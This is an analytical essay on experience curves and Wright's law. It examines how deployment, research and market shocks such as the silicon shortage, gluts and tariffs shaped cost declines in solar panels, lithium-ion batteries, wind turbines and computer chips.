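| GW | 1.7 | 5.9 | 17 | 30 | 51 | 109 | 146 | 242 | 465 | 602 | 698 |

Installations grew 93 percent in 2023, 28 percent in 2024 and 16 percent in 2025. China now accounts for about 60 percent of them.

Subsidies weaken the objection that falling prices caused the growth in deployment. Between 2005 and 2012, solar electricity cost more than power from coal or gas, and Pillai attributes the industry's rapid expansion in those years to generous public support. But subsidies don't remove the objection, because cheaper panels still make a solar system more profitable when its electricity sells at a guaranteed price.

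### A steeper curve as well as faster growth

The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics is a yearly report by manufacturers and research institutes. Its latest edition, ITRPV (2026), plots the price of panels at the end of each year against cumulative shipments. The learning rate is 26.0 percent for 1976 to 2025 (a Wright exponent of 0.43), but 40.8 percent for 2006 to 2025 (an exponent of 0.76).

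In a first estimate using the three-way split described earlier, faster deployment accounts for 4.7 points of the 15-point acceleration in the annual price decline, and the steeper exponent accounts for 10.2. Before the boom, cumulative production grew 23 percent a year, doubling about every three years. With the exponent of 0.38 from the older data, that implies prices fell 8.8 percent a year. From the end of 2006 to the end of 2025, cumulative shipments rose from about 8 GW to 3,178 GW, or 31 percent a year. With the steeper exponent, that implies prices fell about 24 percent a year.

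On these figures, faster deployment accounts for a little under a third of the acceleration. The calculation does not include a separate trend for progress unrelated to deployment, so if that progress sped up, it would show up as a higher exponent.

The steepening also appears in the long-run rate, which rose from 24.9 percent two editions ago to 25.8 percent in the last edition and 26.0 percent in this one. A few extra years can hardly move an average over half a century unless prices in those years were well below the old trend line.

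Other estimates of the long-run learning rate differ. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, give 26.7 percent, while Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* gives around 20 percent. A review cited in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) found an average of 23 percent and a fourfold range. These differences compound with each doubling. After ten doublings, a 20 percent learning rate leaves the price at 11 percent of its starting level, and a 26 percent rate leaves it at 5 percent.

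Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of prices. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources and uses European prices from 2010 on. ITRPV uses spot prices, which are prices for immediate delivery and respond quickly to a shortage or a glut.

### The silicon shortage and the start year

Most solar panels contain cells made from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers relied largely on wafers that the chip industry had rejected. Solar demand then outgrew this supply, and around 2006 it exceeded the chip industry's demand. Kavlak and colleagues date the resulting shortage and surge in polysilicon prices to 2005–2008. New polysilicon plants eventually ended the shortage.

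ITRPV starts its second line in 2006 because mass production in China began around then. But silicon was also scarce that year, so the line starts from an unusually high price, which makes it steeper.

The shortage also exaggerates the fall after 2008. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that panels cost $4.08 per watt to make in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. If the cost had stayed at its 2001 level until 2008 and then dropped to its 2012 level, it would have fallen 33 percent a year for four years, compared with an average of 12 percent a year over all eleven. Cumulative production grew about 46 percent a year between 2008 and 2012, which would lower cost by about 17 percent a year with an exponent of 0.38. In this simplified history, faster deployment explains about half of the steep fall. Most of the rest is a decline that the shortage had delayed.

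If the line instead runs from the 2001 cost to the price at the end of 2025, the learning rate falls from 40.8 percent to about 32 percent. The shortage therefore accounts for much of the apparent steepening, but the rate is still above every long-run estimate given here.

A second check is to calculate how large the distortion would have to be to explain the whole gap between a learning rate of 40.8 percent and one of 26 percent. Over the roughly 8.6 doublings between 2006 and 2025, it would have to make the ratio of the starting price to the final price almost seven times what it would have been in normal markets. A shortage at the start and a glut at the end could plausibly account for a factor of two or three.

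Using costs instead of prices doesn't fully remove the effect of the shortage. In Pillai's data, panel makers' average gross margin, the share of the sales price left after production costs, was between 17 and 22 percent every year from 2005 to 2010. It wasn't unusually high during the shortage, so much of the extra money probably went to polysilicon producers, and the shortage raised panel makers' costs. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* lists several studies that add the silicon price as a separate variable or drop the older data.

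The margin then fell to 11 percent in 2011 and 2 percent in 2012. Between 2010 and 2012, production costs rose from 78 to 98 percent of the price, which by itself would cut the price by 20 percent. Margins can't keep shrinking for long, so this kind of change produces a one-time drop in price.

### Which changes made panels cheaper

Engineering records offer a way to study costs without relying on the experience curve. In a 2006 study, Gregory Nemet traced the cost of panels to changes in their design and manufacture. Kavlak and colleagues extended this approach. They start with an equation for the cost per watt:

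cost = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (power per panel × yield)

Each item in the brackets is a cost per panel made, and yield is the share of panels that pass inspection. Factory costs cover labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. The method multiplies the logarithmic change in each variable by the average size of the costs it affects, using a type of average that makes the contributions add up.

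For example, efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel converts into electricity, rose from 8 to 13 percent between 1980 and 2001. The logarithm of 13/8 is 0.486, and the average cost in those years, calculated this way, was about $12.30 per watt. Multiplying the two numbers attributes about $6 of the $25 fall in cost per watt to higher efficiency. The table shows the percentage of the fall that Kavlak and colleagues attribute to each change.

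| Change | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per wafer area | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% |

The silicon price matters so little in the second period because 2001 and 2012 both lie outside the silicon shortage. Between 2001 and 2012, factories grew from 13 megawatts of yearly output to 1,000.

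The estimated share of the fall due to larger factories depends heavily on the model. For 1980 to 2001, Nemet's method gives 46 percent, while Kavlak and colleagues' method gives 8 percent. Nemet assumed that all costs per watt fall as factories grow. Kavlak and colleagues apply economies of scale only to factory costs, and measure factory size in panels instead of watts to avoid counting higher efficiency twice. Nemet later concluded in *Solar Photovoltaics* that no single factor explains most of the improvement.

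Kavlak and colleagues assign each change to a broader cause. They count efficiency, wafer size and silicon use as research, yield as learning from routine production, and factory size as economies of scale. For the whole period, they attribute 59 percent of the price fall to public and private research, 22 percent to scale and 7 percent to routine learning. But these are shares of the fall in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. When each period is counted separately by the same rules, research's share drops from 61 percent in the first to 43 percent in the second, while scale's share rises from 19 to 47 percent.

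Little of the fall came from workers improving through repetition. This is consistent with Wright's law, because a growing market can also lower cost by encouraging research and larger factories. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market caused about 60 percent of the fall in cost, assuming half the benefit of research came from private companies. If none of it did, the figure would be about 30 percent.

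Pillai's statistical results seem less favourable to Wright's law. Neither cumulative output nor the scale of production had a significant effect on cost once the regression included the silicon price, the presence of Chinese manufacturers, technical improvements and total investment by the industry. But deployment may lower cost by increasing investment. Pillai found that when the industry bought twice as much manufacturing capacity in a year, it paid about 17 percent less per unit of capacity.

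The regression also covers eight years. It has 99 observations of individual firms, but the silicon price, industry investment and industry output are the same for every firm in a given year. With only eight values of each, their effects are hard to separate.

### Deployment explains the first acceleration, not the second

We can use the cost estimates to compare three periods. The production figures are approximate. The earlier ones come from extending the older growth rate back from ITRPV's total of 3.1 GW at the end of 2003, and the later ones come from subtracting IEA PVPS's yearly installations from its total of 2,973 GW at the end of 2025.

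| Period | Cost per watt, in 2015 dollars | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–2001 | $29.07 to $4.08 | 9.4% | 23% | 25% |
| 2001–2012 | $4.08 to $1.08 | 12.1% | 37% | 20% |
| 2012–2025 | $1.08 to about $0.07 | about 21% | 25% | about 45% |

(The last figure in the cost column is a spot price.)

The first acceleration fits Wright's law combined with an exogenous trend. If half of research counts as a response to the market, as Kavlak and colleagues assume, deployment accounts for about 57 percent of the price fall in the first period and 75 percent in the second. The rest of the fall can stand in for the exogenous trend. On that basis, faster growth in production added 3.3 percentage points to the yearly fall, a slightly higher exponent added 0.4, and slower progress from other sources took away 1.0. The net change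 is the observed 2.7 points, which is less than the 3.3 from faster growth in production, so faster deployment was enough to explain the whole acceleration.

This account fails after 2012. Cumulative production grew more slowly than before, so the yearly fall in cost should have slowed to about 9 percent. Instead it rose to about 21 percent, and several things may have contributed.

- **Better cells.** The most common design in 2025 turns 23.5 percent of sunlight into electricity, compared with 15.2 percent for a typical panel in 2012. Efficiency therefore lowered cost by about 3.4 percent a year, up from 1.4 percent in the previous period, which accounts for 2 of the 12 unexplained points.
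- **A mismatch in the data.** The 2012 figure combines cost estimates for Chinese and more expensive manufacturers, while the 2025 figure is a spot price. If the comparable figure for 2012 was a third lower, that would account for another 3 points.
- **Sales below cost.** If the price at the end of 2025 was 20 percent below full cost, that would account for fewer than 2 points.

These corrections explain a little more than half of the gap, and two of them use assumed figures. The rest may come from even larger factories, cheaper machinery and the continuing shift to low-cost Chinese producers, but the breakdown by Kavlak and colleagues ends in 2012. They also calculated an illustrative scenario in which factories became ten times as large and most other variables improved by 25 percent, which would have reduced cost to 44 percent of its 2012 level. By the end of 2025, the price was about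 6 percent of that level.

For 2010 to 2025, ITRPV attributes a learning rate of 8.0 percent to higher efficiency and 10.5 percent to lower prices per panel. Together, these rates would lower prices by only 18 percent per doubling, which leaves much of the recent price fall unexplained.

### What a glut does to the price

According to ITRPV, manufacturers could make about 1,460 GW of panels a year by the end of 2025, more than twice what they shipped. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure but notes that some older production lines are probably no longer competitive.

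Excess capacity can push prices below full cost because the owner of an idle factory still has to pay for it. If the price covers materials, wages and a little of the factory's cost, the owner loses less money by selling panels than by stopping production. Prices can stay this low until companies close factories or demand catches up.

IEA PVPS reports that Chinese panel prices have fallen by more than 60 percent since early 2023. Cumulative installations grew about 2.5-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. At a learning rate of 26 percent, that growth would lower the price by 32 percent. Much of the recent fall therefore went beyond what the long-run curve predicts.

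Losses explain only part of the difference. Company reports compiled by IEA PVPS show losses of nearly $5 billion since early 2024. Spread over the roughly 1,400 GW shipped in 2024 and 2025, those losses come to about a third of a cent per watt, or 4 percent of the price. The true figure is probably higher because not every company publishes accounts, but it would have to be many times higher to explain a fall of 60 percent. The disappearance of earlier profits, including those of silicon suppliers, could explain more.

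The glut also reversed some of the causation, with lower prices increasing deployment. IEA PVPS found that low panel prices stimulated demand in 2024 from both large solar farms and households.

### Flat shipments and rising prices in 2025

In ITRPV's data, shipments barely changed, from 703 GW in 2024 to 706 GW in 2025. The average price rose about 9 percent, to $0.09 per watt. ITRPV attributes the price increase mainly to China's halt on building more excess capacity.

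Even so, cumulative shipments grew from 2,472 to 3,178 GW in 2025. Under Wright's law, the price should therefore have fallen 10 percent at a learning rate of 26 percent, or 17 percent at the steeper recent rate. Since yearly price changes have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in the older data, missing the 10 percent forecast by 19 points is not very unusual. One year like this is weak evidence against Wright's law, especially when a policy change raised prices.

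Production may not have been flat, either. Jäger-Waldau estimates that solar cell output rose about 15 percent, to 878 GW, and IEA PVPS reports a similar rise in installations. These sources count different things, and panels can sit in warehouses for months. Counting the extra cells would raise the predicted price fall only from 10 to 12 percent.

If shipments stay at 706 GW a year, cumulative shipments will take 4.5 years to double. They would take about 2.7 years if annual shipments grew as fast as cell production did between 2014 and 2025. With flat annual shipments and a 26 percent learning rate, the price would fall 8.3 percent in 2026 but only 4.7 percent in 2030. The price would reach 6.7 cents per watt in mid-2030, or 5.3 cents at the 40.8 percent learning rate.

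The market may shrink. The industry association SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall 8 percent in 2026, from 664 to 612 GW (GreentechLead, *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*). This would be the first yearly decline in more than two decades, and would come mostly from a 24 percent drop in China. In the association's low scenario, installations fall 25 percent (PV Tech). Jäger-Waldau cites forecasts that range from a shrinking market to about 750 GW.

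Such differences in shipments have little effect on the price fall that Wright's law predicts for a single year. The predicted fall in 2026 is 6.5 percent if shipments drop 25 percent and 8.8 percent if they rise to 750 GW.

Material prices could easily have a larger effect. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) reports that silver reached a record $3,729 per kilogram in January 2026 and fell to $2,452 by June. At about 10 milligrams per watt, the silver in a panel cost 3.7 cents per watt at the peak and 2.5 cents in June. That 1.2-cent difference is more than the price fall that Wright's law predicts for the year.

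Prices later in 2026 show no clear trend. In early August, PV Tech reported a monthly drop of 3.6 percent for one common type of silicon wafer. The median price of panels assembled in the United States stayed at $0.30 per watt in July, more than three times the spot price in ITRPV's data.

A longer period of flat shipments would be a better test, but still a weak one. If the price kept falling at its older rate of 12.1 percent a year regardless of production, it would reach 5.2 cents by mid-2030, compared with 6.7 cents under Wright's law with the 26 percent learning rate. That gap is about 24 percent on a logarithmic scale, while independent yearly noise of 15 percentage points would add up to a standard deviation of about 32 over 4.5 years. So even if shipments stayed flat until cumulative production doubled, the price data might not distinguish the two laws.

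## Batteries and wind turbines: two different responses to a deployment boom

Lithium-ion batteries and wind turbines have also had long deployment booms, but their prices responded differently. Battery prices fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, while turbine prices fell by about 5% and rose for several years of the boom. In both industries, an analyst can make a bend in the trend appear or disappear by choosing different years or a different measure of the product.

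### Rebuilding the price record

Battery makers produce cells, the sealed units that store energy, and combine them into packs with wiring, cooling and electronics. Buyers compare prices per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage capacity. Most sales are private deals between companies, so the price history comes from a mix of consultants' estimates, government statistics and presentations. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, collected 25 price series for cells and traced them to their original sources where they could. Prices fell by 4.8 to 23 percent a year, depending on the series. Extrapolations of the series that earlier researchers used differ by almost twenty years on when cells would reach $75 per kWh.

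Ziegler and Trancik then combined the most reliable series into a single record. Prices had fallen about 97 percent since companies began selling the cells in 1991. Between 1992 and 2016 they fell 13.1 percent a year, and 20.4 percent with each doubling of the cumulative number of cells, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.33. They also fell about 40 percent with each doubling of cumulative patent filings. All three relationships fit the data well, as expected when production and patents both grow fairly steadily.

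Prices fell by about 13 percent a year both for cylindrical cells, the oldest shape, and for cells of all shapes, but the number of cylindrical cells grew more slowly. Sahal's identity implies that cumulative production grew about 36 percent a year for cylindrical cells and 43 percent for all cells. If both had an exponent of 0.33, the price of cylindrical cells would have fallen only about 11 percent a year. (Growth rates and calculations with the exponent use continuous rates, while yearly price falls for batteries are ordinary percentages.)

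Makers of differently shaped cells use many of the same materials and inventions, so they probably share experience, which would weaken the apparent support for the calendar rule. When Ziegler and Trancik plotted the price of cylindrical cells against the number of all cells, the learning rate dropped from 24.0 to 21.7 percent, close to the 20.4 percent for cells in general. The learning rate therefore depends on how an analyst defines the technology, even with perfect data.

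### Counting energy density

Price per kWh leaves out much of what buyers wanted. Ziegler points out in MIT News' *Study reveals plunge in lithium-ion battery costs* that cheaper batteries already existed when lithium-ion cells came into use. People chose lithium-ion because it made phones and power tools small and light enough to carry. Between 1991 and 2018, the energy density of the best cells rose from about 200 to over 700 watt-hours per litre.

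Ziegler and Trancik counted this improvement by dividing the price per kWh by energy density, which treats a doubling of density as equivalent to a halving of price.

| Measure | Cells | Yearly fall | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per kWh | All shapes | 13.1% | 20.4% |
| Price per kWh | Cylindrical | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Price per kWh, divided by energy density | All shapes | 17.1% | 26.6% |
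| Price per kWh, divided by energy density | Cylindrical | 17.4% | 30.9% |

The equal weighting is an assumption. A phone maker would probably pay more for density than the owner of a large battery beside a power station, who has plenty of room.

Counting density makes the trend steeper but doesn't by itself bend it. A bend can appear when designers change priorities. Suppose battery makers stopped improving density and put all their effort into price, with no change in the overall pace of progress. The price per kWh would then fall 17 percent a year instead of 13, while the combined measure would stay on its old trend. Ziegler and Trancik describe the opposite shift at Ford, which first focused on making the Model T cheaper, then turned to comfort, performance and safety with the Model A. The price per car left its experience curve, although the cars were still improving.

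Battery makers have recently prioritised price by shifting towards lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, which cost less than cells with nickel and cobalt but hold less energy per litre. According to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), LFP packs averaged $81 per kWh in 2025 and packs with nickel, manganese and cobalt averaged $128. In a market with only these two types, an increase in LFP's share from 40 to 60 percent would lower the average price by about 9 percent, even if neither type got cheaper. The survey average fell 8 percent in 2025, and BloombergNEF lists the shift to LFP among the causes.

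### Did electric cars bend the trend?

Ziegler and Trancik calculated a learning rate for every period of seven years or more between 1991 and 2016. The estimates varied so widely that, together with those for cylindrical cells, they covered nearly all previously published rates. The starting year has a large effect because the industry grew so fast at first. Measured in energy capacity, the yearly market grew nearly a million-fold from 1991 but only about 50,000-fold from 1992, so starting one year later removes about four doublings.

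The average learning rate showed no clear trend in more recent periods. If technical returns had permanently improved or worsened, later periods should have had consistently higher or lower rates. A bend in the price trend before 2016 would therefore more likely have come from production growth.

The market grew very rapidly until 1996 and more slowly afterwards, so under Wright's law prices should also have started to fall more slowly, and they seem to have done so. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) puts the average price of cylindrical cells at about $990 per kWh in 2000 and $260 in 2010–2015, a fall of about 10 percent a year. According to a summary in The Economist quoted by MIT News, output doubled five times between 2006 and 2016, or about 35 percent a year. With an exponent of 0.33, that growth implies a price fall of about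 11 percent a year. The two rates are close, although the periods overlap only in part.

Electric cars created a large new market during those years, but the total energy capacity sold did not grow noticeably faster in Ziegler and Trancik's data. The cars may have kept growth high when demand from phones and laptops alone would have slowed. If so, they prevented a downward bend in growth, and an analyst who looked only at the price trend would miss their effect.

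Japanese government statistics list car cells separately from 2012 on. The price of car cells fell much faster than that of most other cells until 2015, then more gradually. A separate experience curve would produce this pattern for such a new product, but larger orders and shrinking profit margins could also produce it.

### The price rises of 2022 and 2026

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, has tracked the average price of battery packs since 2010. The price changes in the table are adjusted for inflation, but each price is in the dollars used in its own survey, so the changes don't match the prices exactly.

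| Year | Average pack price per kWh | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $151 | +7% |
| 2023 | $139 | −14% |
| 2024 | $115 | −20% |
| 2025 | $108 | −8% |
| 2026 | $117 | +5% |

The increase in 2022 was the first in the survey's history. BloombergNEF's *LITHIUM-ION BATTERY PACK PRICES RISE FOR FIRST TIME* (2022) attributes it to inflation and more expensive raw materials and components. Batteries are sensitive to material prices because materials make up most of their cost. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that the cathode, the positive electrode, accounted for 34 percent of the cost of a cell in the early 2010s. At that share, a 50 percent rise in the price of cathode material makes the cell 17 percent more expensive, which is more than the yearly fall in cost that Wright's law would normally predict.

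Prices then dropped quickly. Energy-Storage.News' *Lithium-ion battery pack prices fall 20% in 2024* (2024) calls the fall the largest since 2017 and lists cheap metals, economies of scale and too many cell factories among the causes. Metal prices rose again in 2025, but Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) reports that pack prices still reached a record low, helped by overcapacity and competition.

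In the latest survey, published on 1 December 2026, prices rose only 2 percent for electric car packs but 23 percent for stationary storage packs, such as those connected to the power grid (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*). BloombergNEF expected storage deployments to grow 45 percent that year, according to Colthorpe's *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year 'growth surge' in 2026* (2026). Demand in China exceeded expectations and made LFP batteries scarce, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Faster deployment raised prices here because orders can grow more quickly than factories can. The same growth adds to cumulative production, which may lower costs later, so a boom can raise prices over one year and lower them over ten.

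The rise also followed an unusually steep fall in 2025, when storage packs became 45 percent cheaper. Even after the increase, they cost about a third less than in 2024.

Trade policy also had a large effect. Pack prices rose 16 percent in North America, where tariffs and local production added to costs, and fell 4 percent in Europe, where buyers had better access to cheap Chinese batteries. Technical progress can hardly explain a 20-percentage-point gap between two regions in one year.

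Whether the long-run trend has bent depends on where one divides it. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) puts the 2026 price 92 percent below the 2010 level after inflation. Combined with the yearly changes in the table, this gives the following rates:

| Division of the record | Yearly fall before | Yearly fall after |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2021 and 2021–2026 | 18% | 7% |
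| 2010–2022 and 2022–2025 | 16% | 14% |

The price decline appears to have slowed by more than half in the top row, but it has hardly changed in the bottom row. The rows differ because both price rises occur in the later period of the top row, whereas the later period of the bottom row starts at a price peak and ends at a low.

Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery supply chain research, told Kothari that shortages and policy changes typically don't alter the path of prices over five or ten years. The five years from 2021 to 2026 look like an exception, though two more years of falling prices could change that. Stoikou expects prices to keep falling, but more slowly than before. Wright's law also predicts that price declines will gradually slow as the industry matures, so slower declines would not show that the technology had become harder to improve.

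### Research after the product is on sale

Ziegler and colleagues also analyzed why battery costs fell. They compared one standard type of cylindrical cell, slightly larger than an AA battery, as companies made it in 1995–2000 and in 2010–2015. Its estimated cost dropped from about $810 to $210 per kWh between those periods. They wrote the cost as an equation and assigned part of the fall to each variable, as Kavlak and colleagues did for solar panels.

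Fitting more charge into the same cell accounted for 38 percent of the drop in cost. The cathode's capacity rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours, so the cost of the metal can and of running the factory was spread over nearly twice as much stored energy. Cheaper cathode materials contributed 18 percent. Reductions in non-material costs, such as labour and equipment, contributed 14 percent, but the data are poor and the plausible range is 1 to 26 percent.

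When the causes are grouped more broadly, research accounts for 54 percent of the fall, economies of scale for about 30 percent, learning from routine production for 2 percent and other causes for 14 percent. The grouping involves some judgement. For example, Ziegler and colleagues could not tell why cathode materials got cheaper, so they divided that saving equally among research, scale and other causes. Research nearly always remained the largest cause when they tried different divisions.

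Companies sold lithium-ion batteries throughout this period. *The reasons behind lithium-ion batteries' rapid cost decline* (Chandler, 2021) quotes Ziegler as saying that "the R&D contribution didn't end when commercialization began," although some analysts had expected research to matter less by then.

This weakens the case for production as the driver, but how much depends on why companies and governments paid for the research. If none of it responded to the size of the market, production accounts for only the 32 percent from scale and routine learning. Doubling the growth of production would then make costs fall about 1.3 times as fast. If half the research responded to the market, costs would fall 1.6 times as fast, and if all of it did, 1.9 times. The cost equation can't show which is right. Ziegler and colleagues think that policies to promote electric cars very likely encouraged private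 research as well as larger factories, but much of the basic science is older than the product.

The newer cells in the comparison also date from before most of the growth in electric cars. For solar panels, economies of scale overtook research as factories grew. Ziegler and colleagues leave open whether the same will happen with batteries.

### Wind turbines: much growth, little fall in price

Wind turbines have the lowest exponent of the 51 products in Lafond and colleagues' data. Over 19 years, their cumulative production grew 36 percent a year, slightly faster than for solar panels, but their cost fell only 4 percent a year. The exponent of 0.07 corresponds to a learning rate of about 5 percent.

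The growth of cumulative turbine production had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so turbines are among the nine products whose data should help distinguish Wright's law from the calendar rule. Lafond and colleagues' method gives the most weight to years of fast growth. Their published averages imply that it would have given an exponent of about 0.06 if cost had fallen 3.8 percent every year regardless of production, and 0.11 if cost had followed production exactly. The actual exponent is closer to the calendar rule's value, but its standard error is about 0.02, so the data fit either rule reasonably well.

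The low exponent could also reflect improvements that the cost figures leave out. Turbine buyers usually compare prices per kilowatt of capacity, which is the most power a turbine can produce in a strong wind. Most of the time the wind is weaker, and a turbine with longer blades on a taller tower then produces more electricity from the same capacity. The area the blades sweep grows with the square of their length, so blades 12 percent longer catch about 25 percent more wind.

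Suppose a turbine with longer blades and a taller tower has the same capacity as an older one, costs 10 percent more to build and run, and produces 25 percent more electricity a year. The price per kilowatt rises 10 percent, but the cost per unit of electricity falls 12 percent. Turbine makers who keep enlarging blades and towers can therefore keep lowering the cost of electricity while the price per kilowatt barely changes or rises.

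### The cost of wind power in the United States

The usual measure of cost per unit of electricity is the levelised cost. It is the yearly share of construction cost, including interest and taxes, plus the yearly running cost, all divided by the electricity produced in a year. Bolinger, Wiser and O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *Levelized cost-based learning analysis of utility-scale wind and solar*, calculated it for most large American wind farms. In 2020 dollars, the average fell from $440 per megawatt-hour for farms that opened in 1982–1984 to $32 for those that opened in 2020.

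Some of this fall had nothing to do with wind technology. For instance, interest rates dropped across the economy in the 1980s. Bolinger and colleagues adjusted the costs for interest rates, taxes, steel prices, exchange rates and regional differences in wind and wages. This lowers the learning rate from 18 to 15 percent, which is still about three times the rate for turbines in Lafond's data. The two figures cover different places and years, so the choice of cost measure explains only part of the gap. But figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) show a similar contrast. Bolinger and colleagues cite its learning rate of 32 percent for the levelised cost of onshore wind between 2010 and 2020, and note that the rate is much lower for construction cost alone.

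The American experience curve has two clear bends, around 2006 and 2010. Between those years the learning rate was −10 percent, meaning cost rose 10 percent with each doubling of the world's wind capacity. From 2010 to 2020 the learning rate was 40 percent.

Several things made wind power more expensive during the first of these periods. The dollar weakened, which raised the price of imported parts, and materials, fuel, labour and warranties all cost more. Expensive natural gas made wind power more competitive, which may have let turbine makers raise prices to improve their poor profits. After the financial crisis, the government offered grants in proportion to construction cost, and developers used them to finish projects that were expensive or had weaker winds. The adjusted figures remove the effects of steel prices and exchange rates, but not of profits, so the rise doesn't measure changes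 in the technology alone.

Changes in the speed of deployment can't explain these bends. Global capacity grew from 67 gigawatts around 2006 to 211 around 2010, or about 29 percent a year, and then to 740 in 2020, or about 13 percent a year. Under Wright's law with a fixed exponent, cost should have fallen faster in the first period. Instead, the learning rates imply that cost rose about 17 percent in those four years and then fell about 60 percent in the next ten.

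Bolinger and colleagues suggest that the fast learning after 2010 may just make up for the earlier rise in cost. This fits the data fairly well, since cost fell about 20 percent per doubling across both periods together, close to the long-run 15 percent. A forecaster who started in 2010 would have begun from an unusually high cost and mistaken part of the recovery for better technical returns. The same can happen with solar panels when the record starts during the silicon shortage.

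### How much a boom can add

The table shows how much faster cost would fall under Wright's law if cumulative production grew by 10 more percentage points a year, and how long the extra fall would take to cancel a 17 percent price increase like the one in American wind power.

| Product and measure | Exponent | Extra yearly fall in cost | Years to cancel a 17% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines, Lafond's data | 0.07 | 0.7 points | 22 |
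| American wind power, levelised cost | 0.23 | 2.3 points | 7 |
| Battery cells, price per kWh | 0.33 | 3.3 points | 5 |
| Battery cells, counting energy density | 0.45 | 4.5 points | 3.5 |

These are probably upper estimates, because the exponents include any exogenous progress. For turbines, even the upper estimate is too small to detect, so a production boom could lower prices exactly as Wright's law predicts without visibly bending the trend. Yearly changes in turbine costs have a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points in Lafond's data. If the noise is independent from year to year, a ten-year average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is twice the effect of the extra growth.

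## Research effort as the input: the case of computer chips

Research accounts for more than half of the fall in cost in the engineering breakdowns for solar panels and battery cells, so cumulative production may be only a rough measure of what drives progress. Economists have an equation that uses research effort as the input instead. It similarly implies that steady progress can depend on steadily growing effort, and that the trend bends when the growth of effort changes.

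### The ideas equation

In the growth models of the early 1990s, more researchers meant faster economic growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised economies contradicts this, and changed the equation for new ideas to fit the record. With A for the level of technology and E for research effort, it is

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × E^l

Here c is a constant. The exponent l measures how much progress increases with added effort at a given moment, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder further percentage gains become as the technology advances. If b is zero, a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever.

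Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, a:

a = c × A^(−b) × E^l

For a to stay constant, E^l has to grow as fast as A^b. If effort grows at rate e, this means that l × e = b × a, so in the long run

a = (l/b) × e

This has the same form as Sahal's identity rearranged as m = w × g, with l/b in place of the Wright exponent. If l is 1, the equation can be solved exactly, and A^b rises each year by an amount proportional to that year's effort. Once early effort is a small part of the total, technology follows a power law in cumulative research effort with exponent 1/b, which is Wright's law with research in place of units made.

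### Eighteen times as many researchers

In the best-known application to a single technology, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues added up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip equipment from 1971 to 2014. They used patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. They divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. As an OECD chapter points out, this is not a headcount, because R&D budgets also pay for equipment and materials.

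Effort measured this way grew 6.8 percent a year. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. The growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

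Technical returns, as used here, concern *proportional* increases in the input, so they may not have changed at all despite the severe fall in progress per researcher. Taking l as 1, Bloom and colleagues divide 7 by 35 to get a b of 0.2. Technology then rises with the fifth power of cumulative research, so each doubling of cumulative research multiplies chip density by 32. In steady growth, that relationship holds throughout, even as progress per researcher keeps falling.

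Diminishing returns are much weaker in chips than in the American economy as a whole, for which Bloom and colleagues estimate a b of 3.4. This also explains why companies kept spending more on chip research even as its productivity fell. Productivity fell quickly because research effort grew quickly, and Bloom and colleagues think effort grew because demand for better chips made the extra research worth paying for.

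### If research growth slows or stops

Bloom and colleagues warn that slower growth in research could slow economic growth itself. For chips, the ideas equation shows how long this would take. After a change in e, the growth rate of technology follows

da/dt = a × (l × e − b × a)

This is the same equation as the one for the ratio of annual to cumulative production, with different letters. The table assumes b = 0.2, l = 1 and research effort that had long been growing 7 percent a year. In one case, that growth halves to 3.5 percent. In the other, effort stays at its current level forever.

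| Years after the change | Density growth if effort growth halves | Doubling time | Density growth if effort stops growing | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 35.0% | 2.0 years | 35.0% | 2.0 years |
| 1 | 33.8% | 2.0 years | 32.7% | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 30.2% | 2.3 years | 25.9% | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 27.0% | 2.6 years | 20.6% | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 23.3% | 3.0 years | 14.6% | 4.8 years |
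| 40 | 20.0% | 3.5 years | 9.2% | 7.5 years |

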